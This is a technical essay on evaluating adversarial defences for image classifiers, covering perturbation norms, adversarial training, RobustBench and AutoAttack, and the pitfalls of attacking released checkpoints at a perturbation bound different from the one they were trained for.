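# Evaluating adversarial defences when released robust models were trained for a different perturbation bound

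## Perturbation bounds and released robust models

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Researchers measure robustness by attacking a model and counting how many inputs it still classifies correctly. Very often they attack a model that another group trained and published. That group trained it to withstand changes of a particular kind, up to a particular size. If the new experiment uses a different kind or size of change, it is not obvious how to interpret the result.

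CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, frogs and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 colour values. After ordinary training, a WideResNet-28-10, a common type of convolutional network, labels 94.78% of the test photographs correctly. The public benchmark RobustBench lists the same network's accuracy as 0.0% when an attacker who has its weights can shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An altered photograph of a frog still looks like a frog to a person. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is an adversarial perturbation.

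The *RobustBench* paper (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines adversarial perturbations for a classifier that gives every class a score. A picture is a vector $x$ with correct label $y$. A vector $\delta$ is a successful adversarial perturbation if it lies in a permitted set and the highest score for $x+\delta$ goes to a class other than $y$. Without the permitted set, an attacker could replace a picture of a frog with one of a truck and claim success, so researchers choose a set within which the true label should stay the same. This set is part of the threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes to the input.

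### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers usually define the permitted perturbations by a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation as a single number, and a maximum for that number, epsilon. The norm and epsilon together are the perturbation bound. Suppose an attacker raises the first of three grey pixels by 3 steps, lowers the second by 4 and leaves the third unchanged. The four common norms measure this perturbation differently. L0 is the number of changed pixels, 2. (L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling the perturbation does not double it, but it is still called one.) L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 7. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. L-infinity is the size of the largest single change, 4.

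| Perturbation, in steps | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 3 | 12 | 6.9 | 4 |

The perturbations (3, −4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) are equally large in L2. An L-infinity bound of 4 permits (3, −4, 0) and forbids (0, 0, 5), while an L0 bound of 1 does the reverse. The L-infinity bound of 4 also permits (4, 4, 4), even though it is the largest of the three in L1 and L2. Calling a perturbation "small" is therefore meaningful only when the norm is specified, although a bound in one norm implies a bound, usually a loose one, in each of the others. Papers usually scale colour values from the 0 to 255 range to the 0 to 1 range, so a change of 8 steps becomes 8/255, or about 0.031.

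### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed inputs chosen to maximise its loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training solves $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$, where the loss $L$ is high when a network with weights $\theta$ does badly on a picture $x$ with label $y$. The inner maximum selects the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most on that picture. The expectation averages over pictures, and the outer minimum searches for weights that keep the average low. The training bound is the set $S$, for instance every $\delta$ whose L-infinity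 norm is at most 8/255, and it appears only under the maximum. A low enough loss would guarantee that no perturbation in $S$ fools the network, but the guarantee does not extend to perturbations outside $S$ because the objective does not include them.

For a large network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure starts at a random point of the permitted set around the picture and computes how the loss changes with each colour value. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back to the nearest permitted point if it has left the set. After several rounds the training program updates the weights on the perturbed picture, as it would on an ordinary one. (The older fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes a single step of size epsilon.)

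Experiments suggest, but do not prove, that PGD comes close to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This evidence applies only to the loss within the chosen perturbation set.

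### Robust accuracy and its upper estimates

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within a stated bound. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard for norm bounds even with a single-layer network, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. An input counts as a failure once any attack changes the model's answer, but a better attack might still succeed on the remaining inputs. The measured value is therefore an upper estimate, and for a fixed model, bound and test set, further attacks can only lower the best known value or leave it unchanged. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies the same logic in its "ensemble" accuracy, which takes the worst result for each image over the clean version and four attacks.

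Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no permitted perturbation can succeed on some images. This bound is often far below the true value, but it can be close to the upper bound that attacks give. One small network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under attack. The tradeoff is an accuracy of only 44.73% on unaltered images. Most robust models have no certificate, so only the upper bound from attacks is available.

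### RobustBench and AutoAttack

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench because many published robustness figures reflected weak attacks rather than strong defences. It includes leaderboards and the Model Zoo, a library of released checkpoints (the weights of trained models). Each adversarial leaderboard uses one dataset and one perturbation bound.

| Dataset | Fixed bound | Robust models | Highest robust accuracy |
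|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 59.68% |

The counts come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and the accuracies are those listed on RobustBench in April and May 2026. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones. Separate leaderboards cover common corruptions such as fog, which involve no attacker, and average the score over corruption types and severities. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255 was the most commonly reported of these tasks. New defence papers in 2026 still use that bound by default.

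To enter RobustBench, a model needs a publicly available paper and a checkpoint, which its authors may share privately. A model can be entered temporarily without a checkpoint, but RobustBench marks its result as unverified. The model must also have gradients that are generally non-zero, classify without randomness, and contain no optimisation loop. Defences that break these conditions often show gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial inputs exist. Testing them properly requires an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and no standard method exists for designing one.

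Croce and colleagues intended each leaderboard's bound to match the one used in training, and it mostly does. Seven CIFAR-10 entries carry a note that they use 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255, a negligible difference. MMA training is a more significant exception because it aims at a different margin for each input, so no single epsilon describes its training bound.

The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run one after another at the leaderboard's fixed size, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break:

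1. a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss;
2. the same procedure with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, which depends on gaps between class scores and does not change when all the scores grow by a common factor;
3. the targeted FAB attack, which minimises the norm of the perturbation needed to reach a chosen wrong class;
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that uses the model's outputs and no gradients.

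The documentation that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with the library contains a small run that makes the bookkeeping visible. It takes 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, a model trained for 8/255 and only the two PGD variants. The model gets 46 pictures right to begin with. The cross-entropy attack breaks 19 of them, which leaves 27, and the second loss breaks one more: 26 of 50, or 52%. A plain PGD attack on the same pictures had left 58%. (The model's figure on the leaderboard is 59.53%. Fifty pictures are a demonstration and no measurement.)

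AutoAttack can be too weak. It lowered the reported robust accuracy of a network with "k-winners-take-all" activations from 52.4% to 18.50%, but running Square Attack, a black-box attack, from 30 starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. A black-box attack that beats gradient-based ones is a sign of masked gradients, and AutoAttack now warns users when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points. RobustBench also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found for each model, and ranks models by it.

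That column matters most for defences that add a component to someone else's checkpoint. Across RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards, four such entries have a much lower value in that column than under AutoAttack. Three use MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, and one adds a neural ODE block, a layer defined by a differential equation.

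| Addition and dataset | Checkpoint alone, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

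In every row, the model with the addition appeared more robust than the bare checkpoint under AutoAttack but was slightly or clearly less robust under a stronger attack. The stronger attack on MeanSparse replaced the operator with an approximation when computing gradients. The one on the neural ODE reused perturbations computed on the original checkpoint. These errors arose without a change in the bound, so anyone who also changes the bound has to deal with this source of error too.

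The leaderboards are also ageing. On 2 April 2026, the top model on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity list was from 2024. Bunzel, writing in July, found no model newer than 2024 on any of the four adversarial tracks. (He names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model because he goes by the AutoAttack column.) As of August 2025, the last change to the library's code recorded by Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects repository data, was on 31 March 2025. Stronger models probably exist outside the lists. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported an ImageNet robust accuracy 11.4 points above the previous L-infinity record, and none of its models were among the library's ImageNet checkpoints on 22 May 2026.

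### How reuse leads to a mismatch

The most obvious reason to use a released checkpoint is that training a robust model takes so much compute that few groups can repeat it to test one new attack. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per image needs roughly eleven times the gradient computations of ordinary training, and the training method for the leading CIFAR-10 model also adds 300 million synthetic images.

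Released models also make results easier to compare. Croce and colleagues describe it as common practice to test new L-infinity attacks on two well-known defences, one by Mądry and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues, because both had withstood many evaluations. They also thought two models were too few, because the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points on the first, and some attacks might already overfit to those defences. A library of many checkpoints addresses this concern. It also helps reproducibility, since everyone can load the same weights with a few lines of code, without the differences in architecture and input scaling that make authors' own releases awkward to combine. Results are still comparable only if the evaluation is the same. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests models from the leaderboard without FAB and on a quarter of the test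 images, and its accuracies, including those of the baselines, are about half a point above the official ones.

A library cannot supply a checkpoint for every experiment. In May 2026 the Model Zoo listed L2 checkpoints for CIFAR-10 only, and no L1 or L0 checkpoints for any dataset. Somebody with a new L1 attack, or an L2 attack on ImageNet, must train a model, find one elsewhere or use an L-infinity checkpoint. The last option is the easiest, but it creates a mismatch between the training bound and the attack bound, which is the perturbation bound used in the experiment. Croce and colleagues repeat a complaint that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, had tested models outside their training threat models, so the practice was contentious from early on.

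The mismatch that looks mildest is a different bound size under the same norm. For example, an ImageNet checkpoint trained for 4/255 is attacked at 8/255, perhaps because 8/255 is the usual bound on CIFAR-10. Epsilon is a single argument in the evaluation code, and nothing about the run will look unusual. The two bounds are at least comparable, since the larger one permits every perturbation that the smaller one does.

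That nesting usually disappears when the norm changes, as in the example of (3, −4, 0) and (0, 0, 5). A researcher might attack an L-infinity checkpoint with L2 perturbations of size 0.5. A model's name does not always identify the norm it was trained for. For CIFAR-10 alone, the Model Zoo has two entries called Wang2023Better_WRN-70-16, with the same architecture but different weights. The L-infinity model scores 93.25% on clean images and 70.69% under attack at 8/255, while the L2 model scores 95.54% on clean images and 84.97% under attack at 0.5. The L2 model's higher score under attack does not show that it is more robust, because the attacks differed. The models also differ in clean accuracy, so they have different baselines in any later comparison.

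None of these norms usefully measures the size of some changes. For example, shifting a row of three pixels with values (10, 200, 10) one place to the right and filling the gap with 10 gives (10, 10, 200). The content has barely moved, yet the L-infinity distance is 190 steps, far beyond any bound in the table of leaderboards. The same is true of rotations, other spatial distortions and many colour shifts, so robustness within a norm bound is a poor guide to robustness against them. Fog is not a deliberate attack, but it illustrates the problem. According to the library's documentation, an ordinary network is 74.4% accurate on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with the heaviest fog, while three networks trained for L-infinity are between 22.0% and 38.8% accurate. Adversarial training does help on average over all the corruption types in the same documentation, so whether it helps or hurts depends on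 which change is tested.

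## What an attack outside the training bound can show

A robust accuracy of 20% can mean that a defence failed at the task its designers set, or that it does that task well but failed at a different one. Anyone planning an experiment on a released checkpoint should therefore first decide what the experiment is meant to establish, because that determines which perturbations to allow and which other models to attack for comparison.

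### The stated-bound rule

The usual reference is *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines by Carlini, Athalye and seven colleagues, including Mądry. They write that an attack on a published defence should stay within the threat model its designers stated. In their example, a defence aims to withstand L2 perturbations of norm up to 1.5, so an attacker has to find adversarial examples with an L2 norm below 1.5 to break it. Finding some with an L-infinity norm below 0.1 would be useful research, since it might reveal that the defence has limited value in practice, but it would not count as a break because the designers never claimed robustness to such changes.

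The rule follows from Carlini and colleagues' view that a claim about a defence should be falsifiable, which means that some possible experiment could contradict it. "This model is robust" is hard to falsify, because the designers can dismiss any successful perturbation as too large. "No L2 perturbation of up to 1.5 lowers accuracy below 60%" is much better, since everyone can agree in advance on what would contradict it.

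Under the rule, only the size of the perturbation matters, whichever attack found it. Suppose somebody runs an L-infinity attack of size 0.1 on that L2 defence, using 28 by 28 greyscale pictures. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 2.8, which is outside the stated bound. Changing only 200 of them gives 1.41, which is inside it, so if that picture fools the model, it counts against the defence. An author who works at a different bound can therefore measure each successful example in the defence's own norm and report how many satisfy the original bound, which takes almost no extra work.

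For defences presented as general, Carlini and colleagues recommend broader testing with random rotations and translations, common corruptions, and Gaussian noise of increasing strength, and they ask designers not to train on any of these. They contrast such defences with adversarial training, which aims to resist one specific threat model. I see no conflict between the two pieces of advice, since both call for testing a defence against its designers' claims.

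Papers often leave the bound out of some of their robustness claims. An abstract may include a claim of "improved robustness" while only the experiments specify L-infinity 8/255. An attack at another bound can then contradict the abstract without contradicting the experimental results. Choosing a convenient bound does not protect designers from criticism either, because under the guidelines they should justify its norm and size, and describe a realistic attacker if they claim a security benefit. But arguing that the bound was badly chosen does not show that the defence fails within it.

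### An L1 attack on a model trained for L-infinity

The guidelines cite an early attack on a model from Mądry's group as an example of work that deliberately goes outside a defence's threat model. The group had released an adversarially trained classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and held a public competition to attack it. The rules allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same bound used in training. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped this limit because they considered it an unrealistic constraint on an attacker and a poor measure of how altered a picture looks.

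Their method was the elastic-net attack, EAD. For an original digit $x_0$ and a wrong class $t$, it searches for an altered picture $x$ that minimises

$$c\cdot f(x,t)+\beta\,\|x-x_0\|_1+\|x-x_0\|_2^2 .$$

The term $f$ falls as the score for class $t$ rises relative to the other scores, and it stops falling once $t$ leads by a chosen margin called the confidence. The constant $c$ sets the weight of that term, and the attack finds $c$ by binary search. The other two terms penalise the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm of the change. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on L1, which favours changes concentrated on fewer pixels. With $\beta=0$ the method becomes the older Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but there is no other bound on how much a single pixel can change.

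Sharma and Chen optimised adversarial images from 1,000 random test digits on three undefended networks with the same architecture, then tested them on the defended model, whose gradients they did not use. A targeted attack succeeded if the model assigned the digit to one randomly chosen wrong class, and an untargeted attack succeeded if it assigned any wrong class. For comparison, they ran PGD at perturbation sizes from 0.1 to 1.0 and reported the smallest size that gave its best success rate.

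| Attack (confidence) | Goal | Success | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | targeted | 68.5% | 188.3 | 8.9 | 0.60 |
| Carlini-Wagner (50) | targeted | 92.9% | 117.5 | 8.0 | 0.99 |
| EAD (50) | targeted | 98.5% | 93.5 | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| PGD | untargeted | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| Carlini-Wagner (30) | untargeted | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| EAD (30) | untargeted | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |

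These results do not count as breaking the defence, because the mean L-infinity size of the perturbations is at least twice the permitted 0.3 in every row. For scale, a change of 1.00 turns a black pixel white.

The EAD rows still show that training for L-infinity 0.3 gave little protection against concentrated changes of moderate total size. EAD's perturbations lie outside the training bound because they change some pixels by much more than 0.3. On average, though, they are smaller in both L1 and L2 than a perturbation that changes all 784 pixels by 0.3, which is within the bound and measures 235 in L1 and 8.4 in L2.

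The untargeted PGD row shows much less. Carlini and colleagues point out that an L-infinity change of 0.5 can turn any picture uniform grey, leaving a classifier no better than guessing. They also note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with another label is below 9. PGD's perturbations exceeded both figures. EAD's mean L2 perturbation was 4.2, well under the second figure, and its L1 perturbation was less than a tenth of the roughly 392 needed to turn a black-and-white digit grey.

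Sharma and Chen compared printed examples themselves and found that EAD caused much less visible distortion than PGD at a similar L-infinity size. The untargeted examples they printed used a confidence of 10, where EAD succeeded on only 39.9% of digits. The pictures that looked best therefore came from different settings than the success rates above 90%, and no panel of people labelled the images from either.

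They tested whether training for a larger L-infinity bound would solve the problem, and in their set-up it did not. At 0.3, their retrained model scored 98.16% on clean digits and 91.14% under PGD. At 0.4, both figures dropped to 11.35%, roughly chance for ten classes, and larger bounds did no better. They suggested adding L1 or L2 to adversarial training but did not test a model trained that way. They also reported the attack's success rate only against the defended model. Without the success rate of the same images on a fourth, undefended network, we can't tell how much the L-infinity training had helped.

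The paper's original title was *Breaking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*. Later versions, including the one Sharma and Chen presented at an ICLR workshop in 2018, replace "Breaking" with "Attacking", which is the accurate word under the stated-bound rule.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

One experiment on a checkpoint trained for a different perturbation bound rarely supports all four claims that researchers may want to make: that a particular defence is broken, that it is of limited use in practice, that their attack is stronger than others, and that robust models in general fail.

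An attack breaks a defence only if it stays inside the stated bound and pushes robust accuracy clearly below the lowest known value. If a defence was reported to have 99% robust accuracy and later work lowered that to 80%, a new attack that lowers it only to 85% is not a break. Results at other bounds cannot establish a break, however large the drop in accuracy.

Attacking a model outside its training bound makes sense when the claim is that the defence has limited practical use, because real attackers may not stay within that bound. Evaluators then have to show that an attacker could plausibly make these changes and that people still see the original class. They also need to run the same attack on a similar model without the defence. If the undefended model does just as well, the defence adds nothing against this kind of change. If it does much worse, the defence helps beyond its stated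 bound, and the question becomes how limited its practical use is.

Attacks should be compared using the same perturbation bound, checkpoint, test images and compute. The training bound matters less, since every attack is run on the same weights. In Sharma and Chen's experiment, the comparison of EAD with Carlini-Wagner is better evidence than the comparison with PGD, because PGD was not designed to keep L1 distortion small. Carlini and colleagues also want a new attack tested on models known to be insecure, or made insecure on purpose, to show that it works at all. I would add a checkpoint trained for the attack bound, because an attack that does best on a model never trained on such perturbations may not do best on one that was.

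A claim about robust models in general needs the most evidence: many checkpoints, several training methods, and some models trained for the attack bound. Without that evidence, an author can only make a narrower claim, such as "models trained for L-infinity 8/255 lose most of their accuracy under this L1 attack", which may still be worth publishing.

The table below uses invented numbers to show what the controls contribute. An L1 attack leaves an L-infinity checkpoint with 20% accuracy in all three cases.

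| Case | Undefended model | L-infinity checkpoint | Model trained for this L1 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 0% | 20% | 22% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 60% |

In case A, the L-infinity training helps a little, but training for the attack's bound helps far more, so most of the weakness comes from the mismatch. In case B, even the matched baseline does badly. Only this case begins to support a claim about robust models in general, although a single matched model could simply be a poor one. In case C, the L-infinity training gives no benefit against this attack. An author who tests only the L-infinity checkpoint cannot tell which case the 20% result belongs to.

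The undefended column is also a check on the code. If a plain network keeps 70% of its accuracy under a white-box attack of reasonable size, the attack is probably faulty. The matched column is for calibrating the attack, not for deciding which defence is better. Carlini and colleagues call it meaningless to compare an L-infinity defence with an L0 defence as if they had the same threat model.

### Transfer attacks at 16/255

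Mismatches are especially common in research on transfer attacks. The attacker has full access to a source model (often called the surrogate), makes adversarial examples on it, and tries them on a target model without seeing the target's weights or querying it. Sharma and Chen's experiment was of this kind. Transfer attacks usually use an L-infinity bound of 16/255, which is four times the 4/255 of RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard and twice the 8/255 of its CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The targets often include models trained for one of those smaller bounds.

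There is some disagreement about whether 16/255 is still standard. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes it as relatively easy for strong attacks, reports a rapid move to 8/255 and even 4/255, and uses 4/255 as its main setting. Ten months later, in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used 16/255 to benchmark more than a hundred attacks, citing common practice.

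The benchmark generates most of its adversarial examples on an undefended ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, using 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. The targets include undefended networks and several defences. I-FGSM, a basic iterative method, succeeds on 15.7% of pictures against Swin, an undefended vision transformer, while OPS, the strongest attack in the comparison, succeeds on 96.3%. Against an adversarially trained network, I-FGSM succeeds on 39.7% and OPS on 60.9%, and most of the other attacks score between 39% and 50%.

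The 39.7% for I-FGSM counts every altered picture that the target gets wrong, including any it already got wrong before the attack. Adversarially trained ImageNet models make many such errors, with an average of 28.34% in a separate collection of 17 models. A good part of the 39.7% may therefore have nothing to do with the attack, which would also explain why very different attacks get nearly the same score.

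Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the sharpest criticism of the convention in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They argue that a large untargeted perturbation can damage a picture enough to lower accuracy in many models, even if those models share no particular weakness. They reran seven attacks, generated on an undefended ResNet-50, using 500 pictures that every model had classified correctly beforehand, so errors on the unaltered pictures could not count as attack successes. The table gives the average success rate on three other undefended networks.

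| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

The drop is large, and the attacks still fooled the source model more than 94% of the time at 4/255. I am less sure that the drop proves the explanation, because any attack should do worse when its perturbation limit is a quarter as large. PGD also had the full 16/255 available and fooled the other networks on only 6.2% of images, so size alone does not cause the damage. Random noise and other unrelated distortions at 16/255 would be a more direct test.

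The ranking of the attacks is more stable than the percentages. OPS is first and PGD last at both perturbation sizes. The order of the attacks in between changes, but at 4/255 the gap between MEF and BFA is 1.7 points on 500 images, which is too small to support much of a conclusion.

### Robust checkpoints as targets and as sources

The choice of source model matters as much as the bound. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks on 181 models, using the leaderboard's perturbation sizes. Their defended models came from RobustBench, so the attack bound matches the training bound in most of these experiments. They also reported the error rate without any attack, so readers can see how much error the attacks added.

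| Dataset and target | Error without attack | Added by attacks from undefended sources | Added by attacks from the median robust source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98% | 71.43 points | 20.85 points |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 12.28% | 2.54 points | 9.00 points |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22% | 33.21 points | 8.16 points |
| ImageNet, robust | 28.34% | 1.70 points | 4.22 points |

These are averages over the nine attacks. Robust targets lose very little accuracy to attacks crafted on undefended source models and noticeably more to attacks crafted on robust ones. On robust CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended source added 4.61 points of error, and the best from a robust source added 17.19. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations severely underestimated transfer attacks on defended models because they used only undefended sources.

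When the target is a robust checkpoint, the usual protocol can overstate an attack's danger at the training bound because it tests at a larger one. It can also understate how dangerous the attack could be, because it uses an undefended source model. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

A more robust source does not seem to be a better one. Fenaux and colleagues took ten CIFAR-10 models from across the robustness ranking and found correlations between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that the source's robustness is not a significant factor. With only ten models, though, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

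In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet at 2/255 and then tested transfer at 16/255. That is eight times the training bound, the largest mismatch in this group of studies. Their attack, MIG, uses a measure of how much each pixel contributes to a model's answer. They generated attacks on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, using an undefended and a robust version of each.

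| Source | Accuracy left on robust targets | Accuracy left on undefended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Undefended | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Awad and colleagues find it paradoxical that adversarial training protects a model but also makes it a better source of attacks on other models. The first column supports the second claim quite well, because both rows use the same targets and bound. But the 13.16% is poor evidence that adversarial training leaves models fragile. A direct 20-step PGD attack at only 5/255 reduced the accuracy of the 36 robust models to between 2.8% and 12.8%, so at 16/255 there was hardly any robustness left to test. Comparisons across the top row are also awkward, because the robust models classified only 50% to 72% of clean images correctly.

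*RobustBlack* (2024) reported that adversarially trained models did not collapse under black-box attacks with much larger perturbations. Only TREMBA had a success rate above 30% at extremely large sizes. This seems to conflict with the later collapse to 13.16%, but both findings may be right, because the collapse involved robust sources and targets trained for just 2/255, and the same targets kept 48.09% against undefended sources.

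When the target is undefended, the studies disagree about whether robust or undefended source models produce stronger attacks. Fenaux and colleagues found robust sources far weaker at 4/255 and 8/255, while Awad and colleagues found them somewhat stronger at 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found them much stronger at 16/255. In their tests, plain PGD on a robust Swin model fooled undefended networks 78.5% of the time, more than any specialised attack did from the undefended ResNet-50.

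One possible explanation is that perturbations made on a robust model must be large to work. At 4/255, PGD fools that same robust Swin on only 32.4% of images, so most of the perturbations fail even on the model that produced them. At 16/255, PGD does fool the source model, and the perturbations that fool it tend to fool other models too. The bound is a likely but not established cause of the reversal, because the studies also differ in models and attacks. Still, anyone who recommends robust source models based on results at 16/255 should check the recommendation at a smaller bound.

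Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between four robust classifiers from RobustBench at 4/255, which is also RobustBench's ImageNet bound. PGD had an average success rate of 5.8%, and OPS 5.9%. OPS had led by a wide margin among undefended networks, but it had practically no advantage here. I had this situation in mind when I suggested a checkpoint trained for the attack bound.

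### What the 16/255 convention supports

There is a decent case for keeping 16/255, at least for comparing attacks. A shared setting lets researchers put a hundred methods in one table. Wang, Ge and colleagues used such a comparison to show that several newer attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, an earlier method, and they blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. The larger bound also spreads the scores out. At 4/255, six of the seven attacks in the rerun scored below 9%, and nearly all of them scored zero in the targeted version, which makes them hard to rank. A real attacker also doesn't have to stay within the bound used for training.

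Scores at 4/255 are low only for some kinds of target, which weakens the argument about spread. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reached an average transfer success of 80.4% at 4/255 against purifiers, which are defences that try to clean an image before classifying it. Even this small bound was easily large enough to expose a weakness in those defences.

The argument about real attackers needs evidence that pictures altered by 16/255 still look normal, or that looking normal does not matter in the application. The pictures also have to get past any detector in use. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* tested one detector on examples from about ten attacks and measured how well it separated altered from clean pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.862 at 4/255 and 0.945 at 16/255, so an attack that needs the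 larger size is easier to detect.

Success at 16/255 does not count as breaking a model trained for 4/255, and it gives little idea of how the same attack would do at 4/255. Showing that adversarial training fails at 16/255 would require models trained for 16/255, which none of these studies includes. Such models may be hard to train, as Sharma and Chen found on MNIST when they raised the bound from 0.3 to 0.4, but if so, the difficulty is a result that belongs in the paper.

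Most authors could fix much of this without training any models. They can keep 16/255 for comparison with older work and add a run at the target's training bound. That run would use one robust source model as well as the undefended one, and only images that all the models classify correctly before the attack. If a study is mainly about the bound, a curve over several perturbation sizes is better than two points.

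## Checking a checkpoint and measuring the gap between bounds

Before attacking a checkpoint at its training bound, an author has to find out what that bound is. A RobustBench leaderboard entry is only a hint, because it gives the perturbation size used to test the model. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 for L-infinity perturbations of up to 16/255. RobustBench lists it among the 8/255 models, with a robust accuracy of 58.04%, and its model name doesn't indicate the larger size. An author who took 8/255 as the training bound and attacked the model at 16/255 would wrongly report a twofold mismatch.

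The same mismatch occurs with L2. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) evaluated an ImageNet ResNet-50 at an L2 bound of 2.0. They mention in the text that the model was trained at 3.0, but the column in their results table is headed 2, so a reader in a hurry would copy 2 as the training bound.

The first place to look for a model's training bound is the paper that introduced it, followed by the training code and the model card or README that comes with the weights. The code matters because the bound sometimes changes during training. Addepalli and colleagues begin with a quarter of the maximum epsilon and reach the full value in the last epoch. Once epsilon passes three quarters of the maximum, they also stop requiring the model to keep its original prediction in alternate training steps. "Trained for 16/255"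 is a fair summary of this, but ordinary adversarial training at 16/255 would produce a different model. If the sources disagree, the configuration that produced the published weights should take precedence.

### Pixel scale, normalisation and input size

The same epsilon permits different changes on different pixel scales.

| Pixel scale | L-infinity 8/255 becomes | L2 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
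| 0 to 1 | 0.0314 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 255 | 8 | 127.5 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.0627 | 1.0 |

The scale from −1 to 1 is twice as wide as the scale from 0 to 1, so epsilon has to double. An attack that leaves it at 8/255 can change each pixel by only 4 levels instead of 8, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Typing 8 where the code expects 8/255 removes the limit on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the model look less robust than it is.

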